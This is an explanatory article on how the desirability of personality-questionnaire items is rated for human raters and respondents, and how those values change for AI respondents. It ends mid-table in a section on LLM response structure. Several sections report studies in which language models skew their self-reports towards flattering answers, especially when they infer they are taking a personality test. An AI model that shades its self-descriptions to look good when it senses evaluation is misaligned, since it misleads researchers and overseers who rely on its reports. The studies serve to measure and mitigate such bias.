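# Rating the desirability of self-report items for an AI respondent

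## What an item's desirability is and why it matters for AI questionnaires

Personality questionnaires consist mostly of short statements about the respondent, and agreeing with most of these statements makes the respondent look better or worse. Someone who rates "I make friends easily" as very accurate may well make friends easily, but they may also know that this is a good trait and want to appear to have it. The rating is the same in both cases, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how much the trait and the wish to look good each contribute to such answers. The argument now extends to language models because researchers give them the same questionnaires.

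An *item* is one such statement. The *respondent*, a person or a model, answers the questionnaire by accepting, rejecting or grading each item as a self-description. A *rater* judges how desirable an item is without answering it as a self-description. The rater must know the *target*, which is the kind of being the item describes, such as an adult person or an AI assistant. An item's *desirability value* is its average rating for a stated target, on a scale such as 1 to 9.

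In the *Likert format*, the respondent rates each item separately, for example from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate), and so can claim every good quality. In the *forced-choice format*, the respondent chooses between two or more items, or rates on a scale which fits better. Desirability-matched questionnaires use this format with pairs of items that are about equally desirable, so that neither answer makes the respondent look better.

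### Edwards's correlation

In *The Relationship Between the Judged Desirability of a Trait…* (1953), the psychologist Allen L. Edwards measured people's tendency to say yes to desirable items and no to undesirable ones. Studying this tendency requires only a measure of how desirable each item is. He treated the truth of the answers as a separate question and did not study it, since that would require an independent criterion to check them against.

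One group of college students rated the desirability of a set of traits, and a second group said which of the traits described them. Edwards found that the proportion of the second group who claimed a trait rose roughly linearly with its average desirability rating. *The Influence of Social Desirability Response Set and of Conformity* (Sayer, 1972) gives the correlation as .87 and reports .89 and .90 from later large studies. A correlation of .87 means that desirability ratings account for about three quarters (.76) of the variation between traits in how often people claim them.

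This correlation is calculated across items, between two group averages, so it doesn't measure how closely any single respondent follows desirability. Traub (1961), in *Social Desirability in the Rural High School*, mentions work by Ephraim Rosen in which individuals' self-descriptions often matched the socially desired profile poorly, although the group's matched it closely.

The result has held up. Pedregon (2008), in *The correlation between social desirability and endorsement rate of test items*, repeated the comparison with items from two newer inventories, using the short form of the NEO Five Factor Inventory and 59 randomly selected items from the Schedule for Nonadaptive and Adaptive Personality (SNAP). Pedregon randomly divided 286 participants into four groups. One group rated how desirable the items were, and the other three rated how true the items were of themselves, of their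 friends and family, or of people in general. Self-ratings correlated with desirability at .857 for the SNAP items and .810 for the NEO items, close to the figures from the 1950s. The correlations were nearly as high for ratings of friends and family, at .828 and .803, but all fell below .45 for ratings of people in general.

### Flattery or accuracy

One reading of these correlations is that people tend to favour answers they think look good, so a questionnaire meant to measure sociability or calm partly measures the wish to seem sociable or calm.

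The other reading is that desirable traits are common. W. Grant Dahlstrom, whose objections Sayer summarises, pointed out that an answer can be both desirable and accurate. Most people probably are fairly friendly and honest, and a society that prizes those traits presumably raises its children to have them. Dahlstrom also suspected that the method was circular. Raters may judge an item favourably because it describes them, and similar people will then accept the item because it is true of them too.

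Pedregon's comparison of four groups shows that descriptions of people in general follow desirability far less closely than self-descriptions do. If desirable traits were simply common, both should follow it about equally. Traub reports from Edwards's later work that the correlation is as strong when respondents describe someone they like as when they describe themselves, and that it turns negative when they describe someone they dislike. So the correlation depends a good deal on how the respondent feels about the person described. This counts against the simplest version of the accuracy reading but doesn't rule it out, because people tend to like those who have good qualities and may also be too harsh on strangers.

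There is better evidence that desirable answers are accurate, and it comes from what they predict. *The conceptual link between social desirability and cultural normativity* (Bou Malham and Saucier, 2016) reviews studies in which researchers measured the tendency to answer desirably and removed it statistically from personality scores. The corrected scores predicted outcomes such as job performance worse than the original scores did, whereas they should have predicted them better if the tendency were pure distortion. People who present themselves favourably on such measures also tend to have more satisfying relationships and to cope better with stress, which would be surprising if they were mostly lying.

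The same review adds that someone who answers "Of course not" to "Are you a dishonest person?" may be stating a standard they try to meet, without having examined their conduct. This seems at least as likely as flattery for a language model, because its developer has trained it towards some idea of good behaviour.

Both readings can be true at once, each for different people. Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, imagine two equally extraverted respondents, Jack Enhancer and Jill Fair. Jill rates an item by the behaviour it describes. Jack also considers how popular he feels the item is and shifts his rating accordingly. The two give the same answer to an item with no hint of popularity.

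Their data, from Swedish-speaking volunteers using Likert scales, fit this picture moderately well. People who scored high on desirability scales rated themselves especially favourably on the items with the highest average ratings. In the first of their three inventories, this relation was .37 for a self-deception scale and .31 for an impression management scale, both well short of .87. An item's desirability gives Jack an opportunity, but we can't tell from the item alone whether the respondent is Jack or Jill. Telling them apart requires the independent criterion that Edwards had set aside.

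### Three meanings of "social desirability"

Psychologists use "social desirability" for a property of items, a tendency in respondents, and the scales designed to measure that tendency. Much of the dispute over Edwards's correlation comes from switching between these meanings.

An item's desirability is a property of the statement, relative to a target and a group of raters, and doesn't depend on who fills in the questionnaire. *Socially desirable responding* is when a respondent chooses answers because they look good rather than because they are accurate. A respondent who has the good qualities in question can pick the desirable answer on every item without doing this.

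Scales for detecting desirable responding have trouble with respondents for whom the desirable answer is true. Edwards built one such scale from 39 items of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire for diagnosing mental disorder. Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, objected that many of the items describe symptoms. When a college student denies that his sleep is fitful and disturbed, he may be hiding something, but more probably he sleeps well. In a later study that Sayer describes, Edwards and two co-workers ran a factor analysis of 58 MMPI scales, looking for a few shared dimensions behind the many scores. The largest factor accounted for 38 per cent of the total variance, and Edwards's desirability scale correlated with it at .97. Edwards concluded that several of the diagnostic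 scales were measuring desirable responding, but the result could equally mean that his desirability scale was measuring the absence of symptoms.

Crowne and Marlowe instead based their scale on behaviour that the culture approves of but hardly anyone manages consistently. It has 33 true-or-false items, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone", where the desirable answer is true, and "I like to gossip at times", where it is false. A respondent who gives the desirable answer throughout is claiming to behave better than almost everyone does. Some of the items, such as the one about checking the car before a long trip, make little sense for a language model. In a sample of 120 students, the new scale correlated with Edwards's at only .35, so the two scales shared about an eighth of their variance despite having the same name.

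Under the new approach, people with very good qualities who describe themselves accurately still score high, as Bou Malham and Saucier note. Stöber's modernised scale, presented in *The Social Desirability Scale-17 (SDS-17)* (2001), had the same problem. When students imagined that they were applying for an important job, their scores rose considerably, as they should on a measure of desirable responding. But under ordinary instructions, more agreeable and conscientious people also scored higher, and Stöber could not decide whether this was a flaw in the scale or part of the tendency itself. Crowne came to think that the tendency deserved study for its own sake. Looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1983), he described it as motivated behaviour that arises from a person's goals and beliefs about being evaluated, where others had treated it as an error to remove from tests.

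### How the problem reached AI

Researchers have given personality questionnaires to language models mainly to characterise the models and to use them as stand-ins for human participants. Both uses suffer if the answers are skewed towards whatever looks good. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found that models' answers were skewed in this way.

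They used a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five, the most widely studied set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models graded each item on a five-point Likert scale. What the researchers varied was the number of items in a prompt, and they opened a fresh session for every batch so that no earlier item remained in view. These are the average scores of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with one item per prompt and with twenty:

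| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every trait moved towards the pole that people prefer, by 1.20 standard deviations on average. A shift of that size would take a person from the human average to above about 88 per cent of the population. All eight models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, moved in the same direction. As the number of items rose from one to ten, scores shifted by 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Within a family, the larger and newer models generally moved more. All of these models are now several generations old, so the figures don't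 describe current models.

The design still gets around part of the difficulty that Edwards left. If GPT-4 had a "true" level of extraversion, it did not change with the number of items in the prompt, so the shift must have come from the context. Salecha and colleagues think the models inferred that they were taking a personality test. They base this on two findings. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. And when the prompt said that this was a Big Five survey, GPT-4's answers shifted about as much with one item as they otherwise did with five.

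Another possible explanation is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever the item says. To test this, the researchers reworded all the items with negations, so that agreement counted against the trait. GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54. Acquiescence may therefore explain some of the effect, but a respondent that simply agreed with everything would have shifted in the opposite direction. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling their order and changing the randomness of the model's output made little difference.

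These results don't show which answers were accurate. The one-item answers aren't necessarily more honest than the twenty-item ones, because the one-item averages all lie within two thirds of a point of 3, the middle of the scale, and could just as well come from a model that had too little context to give a firmer answer. The cause of the shift is also uncertain. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview with two of the researchers, Johannes Eichstaedt suggested that models had picked up the behaviour from human text and from training on human feedback, although nobody had trained them to answer personality surveys this way.

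The study also took for granted that the desirable poles were the ones people value in people. The same assumption appears in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), which set out to reduce the problem with a desirability-matched questionnaire. Its desirability values came from two language models that rated how desirable each item was for "an adult person", although the respondents were language models. The choice of target may not matter for many items, but it plausibly does for "I make friends easily". Making friends easily is attractive in a new colleague, but in an AI assistant it could look like a false claim to a social life or a knack for getting lonely users attached. Anyone who wants to say that a model is making itself look good, or to build a questionnaire on which it can't, first has to decide what kind of respondent the items are supposed to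 be desirable for, which Edwards's college students never had to consider.

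## How desirability values for people are collected and what they depend on

Psychologists have used much the same procedure for human targets since the 1950s. They show a group of raters a list of items, tell them what kind of person the items describe, ask them to rate each item's desirability as a number, and average the ratings for each item. A published table of these averages, with a description of the raters and the target, is a set of *desirability norms*. Most steps leave the researcher a choice, and some of these choices affect the values.

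### Collecting the ratings

The item list usually comes from the questionnaire the researcher wants to study or build. *Desirability Scale Values and Dispersions for MMPI Items* (Jackson and Messick, 1960) covers 566 items from the MMPI, the clinical questionnaire from which Edwards drew his desirability scale. Other researchers use single adjectives such as "sociable". Adjectives are quick to rate, and anyone whose questionnaire contains the same words can reuse the values. The values apply less well to full statements, since "I make friends easily" is narrower than "sociable".

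The instruction then names the target. In a common version, raters are asked to say "how desirable you think each trait or characteristic is for an adult person". *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* used this wording and credits it to Sankis and colleagues (1999) and Coker and colleagues (2002). Jackson and Messick's raters judged "whether each statement reflects a desirable or undesirable characteristic" of a person, not specifically an adult. Crowne and Marlowe had ten judges rate 50 candidate items from the point of view of college students, so the judges reported what they thought students would approve of. The word "desirable" doesn't specify whose approval counts, so raters may give their own opinion or their guess about other people's, depending on the rest of the instruction.

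With the common wording, the scale runs from 1 (very undesirable) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (very desirable), with labels on the odd numbers only. Some researchers prefer a scale from −3 to +3. Multiplying those ratings by 4/3 and adding 5 converts them to the 1-to-9 scale, so +1.5 becomes 7. The conversion is approximate because raters may not treat +3 ("extremely desirable") as equal to 9 ("very desirable").

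The raters are often students. Jackson and Messick, for example, used 171 students (83 men and 88 women). Usually one group rates the items and another answers the questionnaire, as in Edwards's original study. But in *Desirability Judgments and Inventory Responses in the Assessment of Personality* (1964), 145 undergraduates rated the desirability of 54 statements and described themselves with the same statements a few days later. Using the same people for both tasks lets a researcher compare each person's answers with their own idea of what is desirable.

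The researcher then averages the ratings for each item to get its desirability value. If ten raters give "I make friends easily" the ratings 7, 8, 8, 9, 7, 8, 9, 8, 7 and 9, the value is 8.0, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the raters differ from one another, is about 0.8. If they give "I keep in the background" 2, 8, 3, 7, 5, 2, 8, 5, 3 and 7, the value is 5.0, or neutral, but only two of the ten raters chose the neutral point. The standard deviation of 2.3 shows this disagreement, which a table of averages alone would omit.

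The last step is to check whether other raters would have produced the same values. The researcher can divide the raters at random into two halves, calculate the values separately for each half and correlate them across items. The correlation is nearly always high, mostly because each value is an average over many raters, and it can be high even when individuals agree only loosely. If the ratings of any two people correlate at *r* across items, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* people's ratings as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With an *r* of only .30 and 200 raters, the reliability is .99.

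### Successive intervals

Averaging the ratings treats the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, although one step may be much larger than the other to raters. Edwards avoided this assumption by using the method of successive intervals, described in *An Internal Consistency Check for Scale Values* (Edwards and Thurstone, 1952). The method estimates the width of each category from the ratings. It assumes that raters' judgments of each item follow a normal distribution along an underlying line of desirability, and it uses the median of that distribution as the item's value.

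An invented example with 100 raters and five categories shows the arithmetic:

| Item | Ratings of 1 | of 2 | of 3 | of 4 | of 5 | Plain average | Scale value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 15 | 39 | 16 | 18 | 3.13 | 1.20 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 26 | 20 | 46 | 4.02 | 2.02 |

For item A, 12 per cent of the ratings fall in category 1, 27 per cent in category 2 or below, 66 per cent in category 3 or below and 82 per cent in category 4 or below. In a normal distribution, these percentages put the boundaries between the categories at −1.17, −0.61, 0.41 and 0.92 standard deviations from the centre. For item B, the same four boundaries are at −2.05, −1.41, −0.41 and 0.10. The boundaries differ because the items have different centres, but the distances between neighbouring boundaries are about the same for both items, as they should be. Averaged over the two items, category 2 is 0.605 wide,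 category 3 is 1.009 and category 4 is 0.508, so the middle category is about twice as wide as the one above it.

The zero point is arbitrary. If the lowest boundary is at 0, the others are at 0.605, 1.614 and 2.122. Item A's median falls in category 3. Twenty-seven per cent of its ratings are below that category and 39 per cent are in it, so the median is (50 − 27)/39 = 23/39 of the way through the category, and the scale value is 0.605 + (23/39) × 1.009 = 1.20. Item B's median falls in category 4, and the same calculation gives 1.614 + (16/20) × 0.508 = 2.02.

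Edwards and Thurstone, working with the US military's food and container institute, checked the method in two ways. They showed that a small number of estimated quantities could reproduce the observed distributions of ratings with little error. They also found that the scale values were linearly related to those from paired comparisons, a slower method in which judges see two things at a time and say which has more of the quality.

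Jackson and Messick applied the method to the MMPI and also reported each item's *discriminal dispersion*, the spread of its judgments along the underlying line. Recent researchers often use plain averages instead. This probably makes little difference when sorting desirable items from undesirable ones. It could matter more when matching two items closely on desirability, especially near the ends of the scale, where many raters choose the last category.

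### Norms for 500 adjectives

In 2023, Britz and colleagues published desirability norms for 500 English trait adjectives. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* used these norms as its human benchmark. Most of the adjectives are translations from an earlier German list, and the rest came from research on personality questionnaires. The researchers recruited the raters through online panels in 2020. All were native English speakers aged 18 to 65 living in the United States.

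Of the 822 people in the final sample, 407 rated social desirability. The researchers split the adjectives into two lists of 250 and gave each rater one list, so every value is an average over roughly 200 people. Raters were told that traits match society's expectations to varying degrees, and they rated each word from −3 (extremely socially undesirable) to +3 (extremely socially desirable). Before starting, they had to pass two questions about what they were supposed to judge. Each list also contained ten invented words, and the researchers excluded anyone who spotted fewer than five of them or gave the same rating more than 30 times in a row.

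The correlation between random halves of the data was .96 for one list and .94 for the other. Men's and women's averages correlated at .99 across all 500 words. Random halves ought to agree at least as well as men and women do, so the split-half and gender correlations were probably calculated somewhat differently, but both are high. The values also correlated at .95 with older desirability ratings across the 340 words the two sets share.

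The averages run from −2.70 to +2.69 and form two clusters, one of moderately good words and one of moderately bad ones, with few words in between. Raters agreed most about words near the ends of the scale and least about those near the middle. Some words therefore appear neutral because favourable and unfavourable ratings cancel out, as with "I keep in the background" in the example above. Britz and colleagues advise researchers who need neutral words to check the standard deviation too, and to consider using only words for which it is small, for example below 2.

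They also found no statistically significant effects of age or sex on the average ratings. This is limited evidence of agreement, because the test could show that older people rate all words higher than younger people do, but if older people rated some words higher and others lower, the differences would cancel out.

Some collections of trait ratings are much larger than the 2023 norms. *The Content, Structure, and History of English Trait Words* presents ratings of 2,847 words by 3,070 English speakers on 24 dimensions. But the 2023 norms are particularly useful here because their raters judged social desirability explicitly and were told whose approval was meant.

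### Personal and perceived social desirability

The traits people would like to have can differ from the traits they think others approve of. Ephraim Rosen's *Self-appraisal, Personal Desirability, and Perceived Social Desirability of Personality Traits* (1956) treats these two kinds of desirability separately and compares both with people's descriptions of themselves. Rosen found that groups match the socially desired profile better than individuals do. This matters for desirability values because they are also group averages, so when people's private standards differ from the social ones in opposite directions, the differences cancel out.

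Other psychologists of the period thought Edwards had picked the wrong kind of desirability. Traub describes studies by DeSoto (1959) and by Cowen, Budin and Budin (1961) which suggested that the tendency to give desirable answers has more to do with personal standards than with social ones. On this view, respondents favour the traits that seem essential to their own well-being, whether or not society approves.

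Group averages are almost the same whether people rate social desirability or how positive a word is for them personally. Britz and colleagues had 407 people rate the social desirability of the 500 words and another 415 rate how positive or negative each word was for them personally. The two sets of averages correlated at .99. Only eight words had a positive average in one set and a negative one in the other. "Eccentric", "introverted", "guarded", "silent", "laconic", "cheeky" and "controlled" were mildly positive for people personally but socially undesirable, and "indulgent" was the reverse. Several of these words describe someone who keeps to themselves, so the disagreement isn't random.

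Nobody made both kinds of rating, so this comparison can't show whether individuals see a gap between their own standards and society's. There is some evidence that individual views matter. *When Perceptions of Social Desirability Differ* (Kleinbub and Seitz, 2026) cites a study by Ludeke and colleagues (2013) in which people differed in how desirable they thought whole traits were, and these differences predicted how much they exaggerated their standing on each trait. A value from a table may therefore describe a population well and still be wrong about how a particular respondent is trying to appear.

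### Agreement between different groups

Edwards regarded judgments of desirability as more or less universal, and much evidence supported him. According to Traub, the values from Edwards's college students correlated significantly with those from high school students, hospital patients with and without psychosis, and Norwegians. Jackson and Messick's values for the MMPI correlated at .964 with an earlier investigator's averages from a different sample.

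*The stability of social desirability judgments* (Diers, 1958) reports the most instructive of the early comparisons, made at the University of British Columbia.

Diers tested whether the desirability values behind the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, a questionnaire made of pairs of statements matched for desirability, would hold for people unlike the American students whose ratings had produced them. Diers had 226 Canadian university students, 70 male Hungarian university students and 40 female delinquents in Canada rate the statements, and scaled the ratings by the method of successive intervals.

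The values from all three groups correlated with Edwards's and with one another, and every correlation was significant at the .01 level. Diers concluded that the groups shared a common idea of what is desirable. With 100 items, though, even a correlation of about .26 would be significant at that level. Diers also checked whether the paired statements still had similar values in each group. They did for the Canadian students, but not for the Hungarians or the delinquents.

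Diers grouped the statements by the psychological needs they are meant to measure and found no significant difference between the Canadian and American students. Compared with these students, the Hungarians rated order and aggression more favourably and affiliation less favourably. The delinquents rated autonomy, change, heterosexuality and aggression higher, and achievement, order and endurance lower. Small samples may have contributed to the mismatched pairs, because an average over 40 people is less precise than one over 226. But sampling error alone wouldn't produce reliable differences between whole groups of statements.

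Two groups' desirability values can correlate highly even when the groups disagree about which items are equally desirable, which is most of what a matched questionnaire depends on. Item lists usually include both very good and very bad traits, and the large gap between these largely determines the correlation. In the norms of Britz and colleagues, the values have a standard deviation of 1.68 across words. If a second group's values differed from these by an unrelated amount for each word, with a standard deviation of half a point, the correlation between the groups would still be .96. But two words with identical values in the first group would typically differ by about 0.7 points in the second, on a scale only six points long.

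Samuel Messick made a related objection in 1960, which Traub quotes. Scale values are averages, and averages from two groups will correlate poorly only if the members of each group agree closely with one another and the two groups differ markedly. We should therefore expect high correlations even if many individuals disagree. Traub's study of pupils in rural Alberta fits this argument. A factor analysis of the ratings showed a broad general dimension of desirability, which was stronger in older pupils, but also several distinct points of view, which differed from those Messick had found in hospital patients.

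Later research is mixed on which differences between raters matter. Kleinbub and Seitz cite work that found cultural differences, though smaller than expected, and other work that found differences between men and women. They also cite a study by Ziegler (2015) in which students imagined applying for a psychology degree and tried to make a good impression. Psychology students presented themselves as less neurotic than they were, whereas students of other subjects presented themselves as more neurotic. The students were answering a questionnaire, not rating desirability, but their answers suggest that two groups can disagree even about which end of a trait is desirable.

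### When the extreme answer looks worse

All the procedures described so far give each item a single value, which assumes that stronger agreement with a desirable item always looks better. Kuncel and Tellegen (2009), in *A Conceptual and Empirical Reexamination of the Measurement of the Social Desirability of Items*, argued that raters should judge each possible answer to an item instead of the item itself. Someone who answers "agree" to "I pay attention to details" seems careful, but "strongly agree" may suggest that the person is obsessive.

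In ratings collected by Kuncel and Tellegen, desirability often did not rise linearly with the level of agreement with an item. The shape of this relation varied so much between items that no general rule could describe it. It could also change for the same item, depending on whether raters thought about work or life in general.

In a second study, participants were told to present themselves as desirably as possible. For some traits, they chose a moderate answer such as "agree" over "strongly agree", explaining that they associated the extreme answer with bad behaviour or worried about how others would see someone who gave it. So the study found, without depending on ratings, that people trying to look good avoided the answer that a single desirability value would have predicted for these traits.

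Kleinbub and Seitz describe three patterns in how desirability varies across an item's answers, which earlier research had found to be common in personality questionnaires. Desirability peaks at the most extreme answer for some items, between the midpoint and the extreme for others, and at the midpoint for still others. They also reanalysed ratings from an earlier pilot study, in which people had judged every possible answer to every item. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.3 and 1.5, so raters agreed closely about some answers and much less about others.

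Rating every answer takes far more work, since a questionnaire of 60 items with seven possible answers needs 420 judgments from each rater instead of 60. That may be why single values remain common. They summarize items of the first shape reasonably well, but researchers can't use a single value to predict how a respondent trying to look good will answer an item whose best answer is the midpoint.

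### How much the raters and the target matter

A desirability value therefore depends on the item, the target and the population of raters. How much this matters depends on how the value will be used. Almost any large group of adults will supply good enough values for testing, as Edwards did, whether people tend to accept desirable items, because the ordering from very bad to very good traits hardly changes between groups. In a matched questionnaire, however, small differences in desirability between items must stay small, and Diers's results show that these differences can change even when the overall ordering holds.

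There is much less evidence about how the target affects desirability values. Most of these studies changed the raters and kept the target an ordinary person, whom the instruction described vaguely or not at all. Raters may well have filled in the details themselves, with students picturing a student and Hungarians a Hungarian, in which case some of the differences between groups of raters are really differences between targets. Kuncel and Tellegen did change the setting in which raters imagined the person, and this altered the relation between agreement and desirability for some items, as other research has found when applicants have a particular job in mind. The high correlations between human groups all come from people judging people, so they do not show that the values would hold for an AI, which has no childhood, friends or job to apply for.

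## Which items change value when the respondent is a machine

Some questionnaire items describe a person and a chatbot about equally well. "I pay attention to details" is probably as desirable for an AI assistant as for an accountant. "I get chores done right away" is less desirable for the assistant because it has no chores. There appear to be no published norms that give values for the same items for both human and AI respondents, so nobody can yet say how many items on a given questionnaire change value or by how much. The existing evidence is indirect and comes mostly from researchers who dropped human items that didn't fit, and from how models answer the remaining items.

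### Four kinds of change

Most of the examples that follow come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection that many questionnaires draw on.

Some items can lose their meaning when the respondent is an AI. "I am the life of the party" presupposes a social life, "I get chores done right away" presupposes a home, and "It helps to turn to my romantic partner in times of need", from a questionnaire on close relationships, presupposes a partner. One rater may read "chores" as routine tasks while another takes the word literally, so the two are rating different items. Other raters will pick the midpoint because they have no opinion. Unless the form offers a "does not apply" option, all these ratings go into the average, and the result looks like any other desirability value.

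An item can become neutral, meaning that raters still understand it but agreeing no longer reflects well or badly on the respondent. Agreeing with "I seldom feel blue" makes a person look good, but it does nothing for an AI that raters believe has no moods. "I start conversations" suggests a friendly person, but most chatbots wait for the user to write first, and few people would think worse of them for it.

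An item that is desirable for a person can be undesirable for an AI, and vice versa. "I take charge" sounds good in a job interview but is less desirable in software that is supposed to do what its user asked. The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR), a questionnaire for detecting flattering self-descriptions, treats agreement with "Once I've made up my mind other people can seldom change my opinion" as flattering, but the same answer looks like a fault in an AI that people need to be able to correct. "I don't talk a lot" changes in the other direction, since it describes a slightly undesirable trait in a dinner guest but would be welcome in an assistant that pads its answers.

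Raters can disagree about whether an item is desirable for an AI. Some will read "I feel others' emotions" as a sign of warmth, and others as a false claim to have feelings. One rater may find "I trust what people say" polite, while another may think it makes the system easier to trick. Surveys of what people want from AI have to allow for such disagreement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) codes whether respondents want or reject qualities such as autonomy and human-likeness.

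This table uses invented values, on the usual scale from 1 to 9, to illustrate how each change would look in a set of ratings:

| Item | Average for an adult person | Average for an AI assistant | Standard deviation for the AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I get chores done right away" | 7.4 | Half the raters choose "does not apply" | – | Loses its meaning |
| "I seldom feel blue" | 7.2 | 5.1 | 0.8 | Becomes neutral |
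| "I take charge" | 6.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 | Reverses |
| "I feel others' emotions" | 7.3 | 5.0 | 2.8 | Divides raters |

"I seldom feel blue" and "I feel others' emotions" have nearly the same average rating for the AI and differ only in their standard deviations. Real rating procedures sometimes combine disagreement among raters with agreement that neither answer is desirable. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which uses language models in place of human survey respondents, annotators marked the desirable answer to questions from two large surveys. The study put three questions, on the economy, income equality and the government's responsibility, in a single category because annotators either disagreed about which answer was desirable or thought that neither was.

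How an item's value changes also depends on which AI the rater has in mind. Taking charge may be undesirable in an assistant that drafts emails but desirable in an agent that has to finish a long software project alone.

### Items that researchers drop and models leave unanswered

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, removed 17 of the Marlowe–Crowne scale's 33 statements as inapplicable to a model because they concerned emotions, thoughts or real-world interactions.

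They used the shortened scale to test for social desirability bias, one of 30 biases they looked for in 20 models. Each model rated how true a statement was of itself, on a seven-point scale, under two prompts. One promised that the answer would stay confidential, and the other warned that it would be public and traceable to the model. A model got the full score of 1 only if it admitted the undesirable behaviour in the confidential version and claimed the desirable behaviour in the public one. The opposite change scored −1. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models.

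Researchers can compare two audiences without knowing which answer is true, just as Salecha and colleagues could when they varied the number of items in a prompt, but either method still requires knowing which answer is desirable. Malberg and colleagues describe no new judgments of desirability, so their scoring appears to rest on what Crowne and Marlowe's judges thought desirable for college students.

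An item's desirability is separate from whether it applies to a model. Another Marlowe–Crowne statement, "I am sometimes irritated by people who ask favors of me", describes an emotion, so it meets the criterion for removal. Yet agreeing with it would look bad for an AI assistant, probably worse than for a person, because the assistant's job is to do favours. A researcher who drops every item about feelings may therefore drop some of the most undesirable ones.

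An item that applies to a chatbot could keep its desirability value but stop working as a sign of self-flattery. The Marlowe–Crowne scale relies on the desirable answer being untrue of nearly everyone. "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" is presumably still desirable for a chatbot. But few people always admit their mistakes, whereas a chatbot that apologises whenever a user objects may come close.

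More systematic judgments of fit are consistent with Malberg and colleagues' decision to drop half the scale. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) assessed the content validity of five Big Five questionnaires for language models, meaning how well the items suit what they are supposed to describe. Items adapted for models could reach a sufficient level, but the original human items did not. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the figures. On an index from 0 to 1, where .80 is the usual minimum, a standard 120-item questionnaire and the Machine Personality Inventory both scored .29 for chatbots.

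Models also leave some items written for humans unanswered, more often on some scales than on others. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. When a model had not chosen a valid option after a fixed number of retries, they recorded the item as unanswered instead of discarding it. Overall, 13.32 per cent of items were unanswered. The rates were highest for the two extraversion scales (35.56 and 24.89 per cent), emotional stability (27.44) and loyalty to one's group (26.67). They were below 3.4 per cent for social dominance, sadistic impulses and excuses for immoral behaviour.

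This fits the idea that items about parties, moods and group membership are the most likely to lose their meaning, while models have little trouble with items that mainly invite approval or condemnation. But a model may also leave an item unanswered because of a refusal or a formatting error. The rate of unanswered items ranged from 1.94 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.81 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2, and every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese. Skipping can't replace the judgment of raters because it depends on more than the item itself.

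### One component across 45 questionnaires

The broadest evidence on how models answer human items comes from Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires, one item per request, on subjects from personality and empathy to religion and anxiety. In the main prompt, they told the model only that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire, not who it was.

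For each questionnaire, the researchers first combined the items into a weighted sum that reflected a main pattern of differences between models, which gave every model one score per questionnaire. They then ran a principal component analysis on the table of 50 models by 45 scores. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation among them, then the next best sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

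The first component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and the second for 12.0 per cent. If the 45 scores from 50 models were unrelated, the first component would account for about 8 per cent by chance. The 47.1 per cent does not apply to the raw answers, which vary much more. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the first component at more than .50 in absolute value. An empathy questionnaire (.946) and the BIDR (.910), which is designed to detect flattering answers, were among the strongest.

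Models with higher scores agreed more with items such as "I am confused about how I feel". Cohere's small model Command R7B had the highest score, 8.05, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest, −10.34. The ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, so models from the same company can have very different scores.

Plisiecki and colleagues suspected that the component partly reflected how readily models claim to have experiences, so they asked the models to answer as a typical human would, which lets a model describe feelings without claiming them. The variance between models fell by about 61 per cent for a typical item. For "How I dress is important to me", the variance was 12.6 times as large when the prompt left the respondent unspecified as when it asked for a typical human's answer. That item clearly loses its meaning for a model, but the ratio was even higher (18.0) for "Is curious about many different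 things", which applies to a model fairly well. Models evidently differ in how they describe themselves even when an item makes sense for them.

The researchers then had people rate the items. Three psychology students in Poland, who did not know the hypothesis, scored 300 items on six properties using seven-point scales. For 289 of these items, the researchers could also calculate how strongly the models' answers correlated with the models' scores on the component. They used the six ratings to predict this correlation, after a standard transformation:

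| Property of the item | Agreement between raters (alpha) | Correlation with the item's link to the component | Coefficient with all six properties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner-life content | .645 | .225 | .233 |
| Observable behaviour | .677 | −.227 | −.093 |
| Beliefs and judgments | .481 | −.052 | .036 |
| Dependence on the human world | .098 | −.031 | −.011 |
| Pleasantness | .781 | −.316 | .033 |
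| Social desirability | .726 | −.385 | −.406 |

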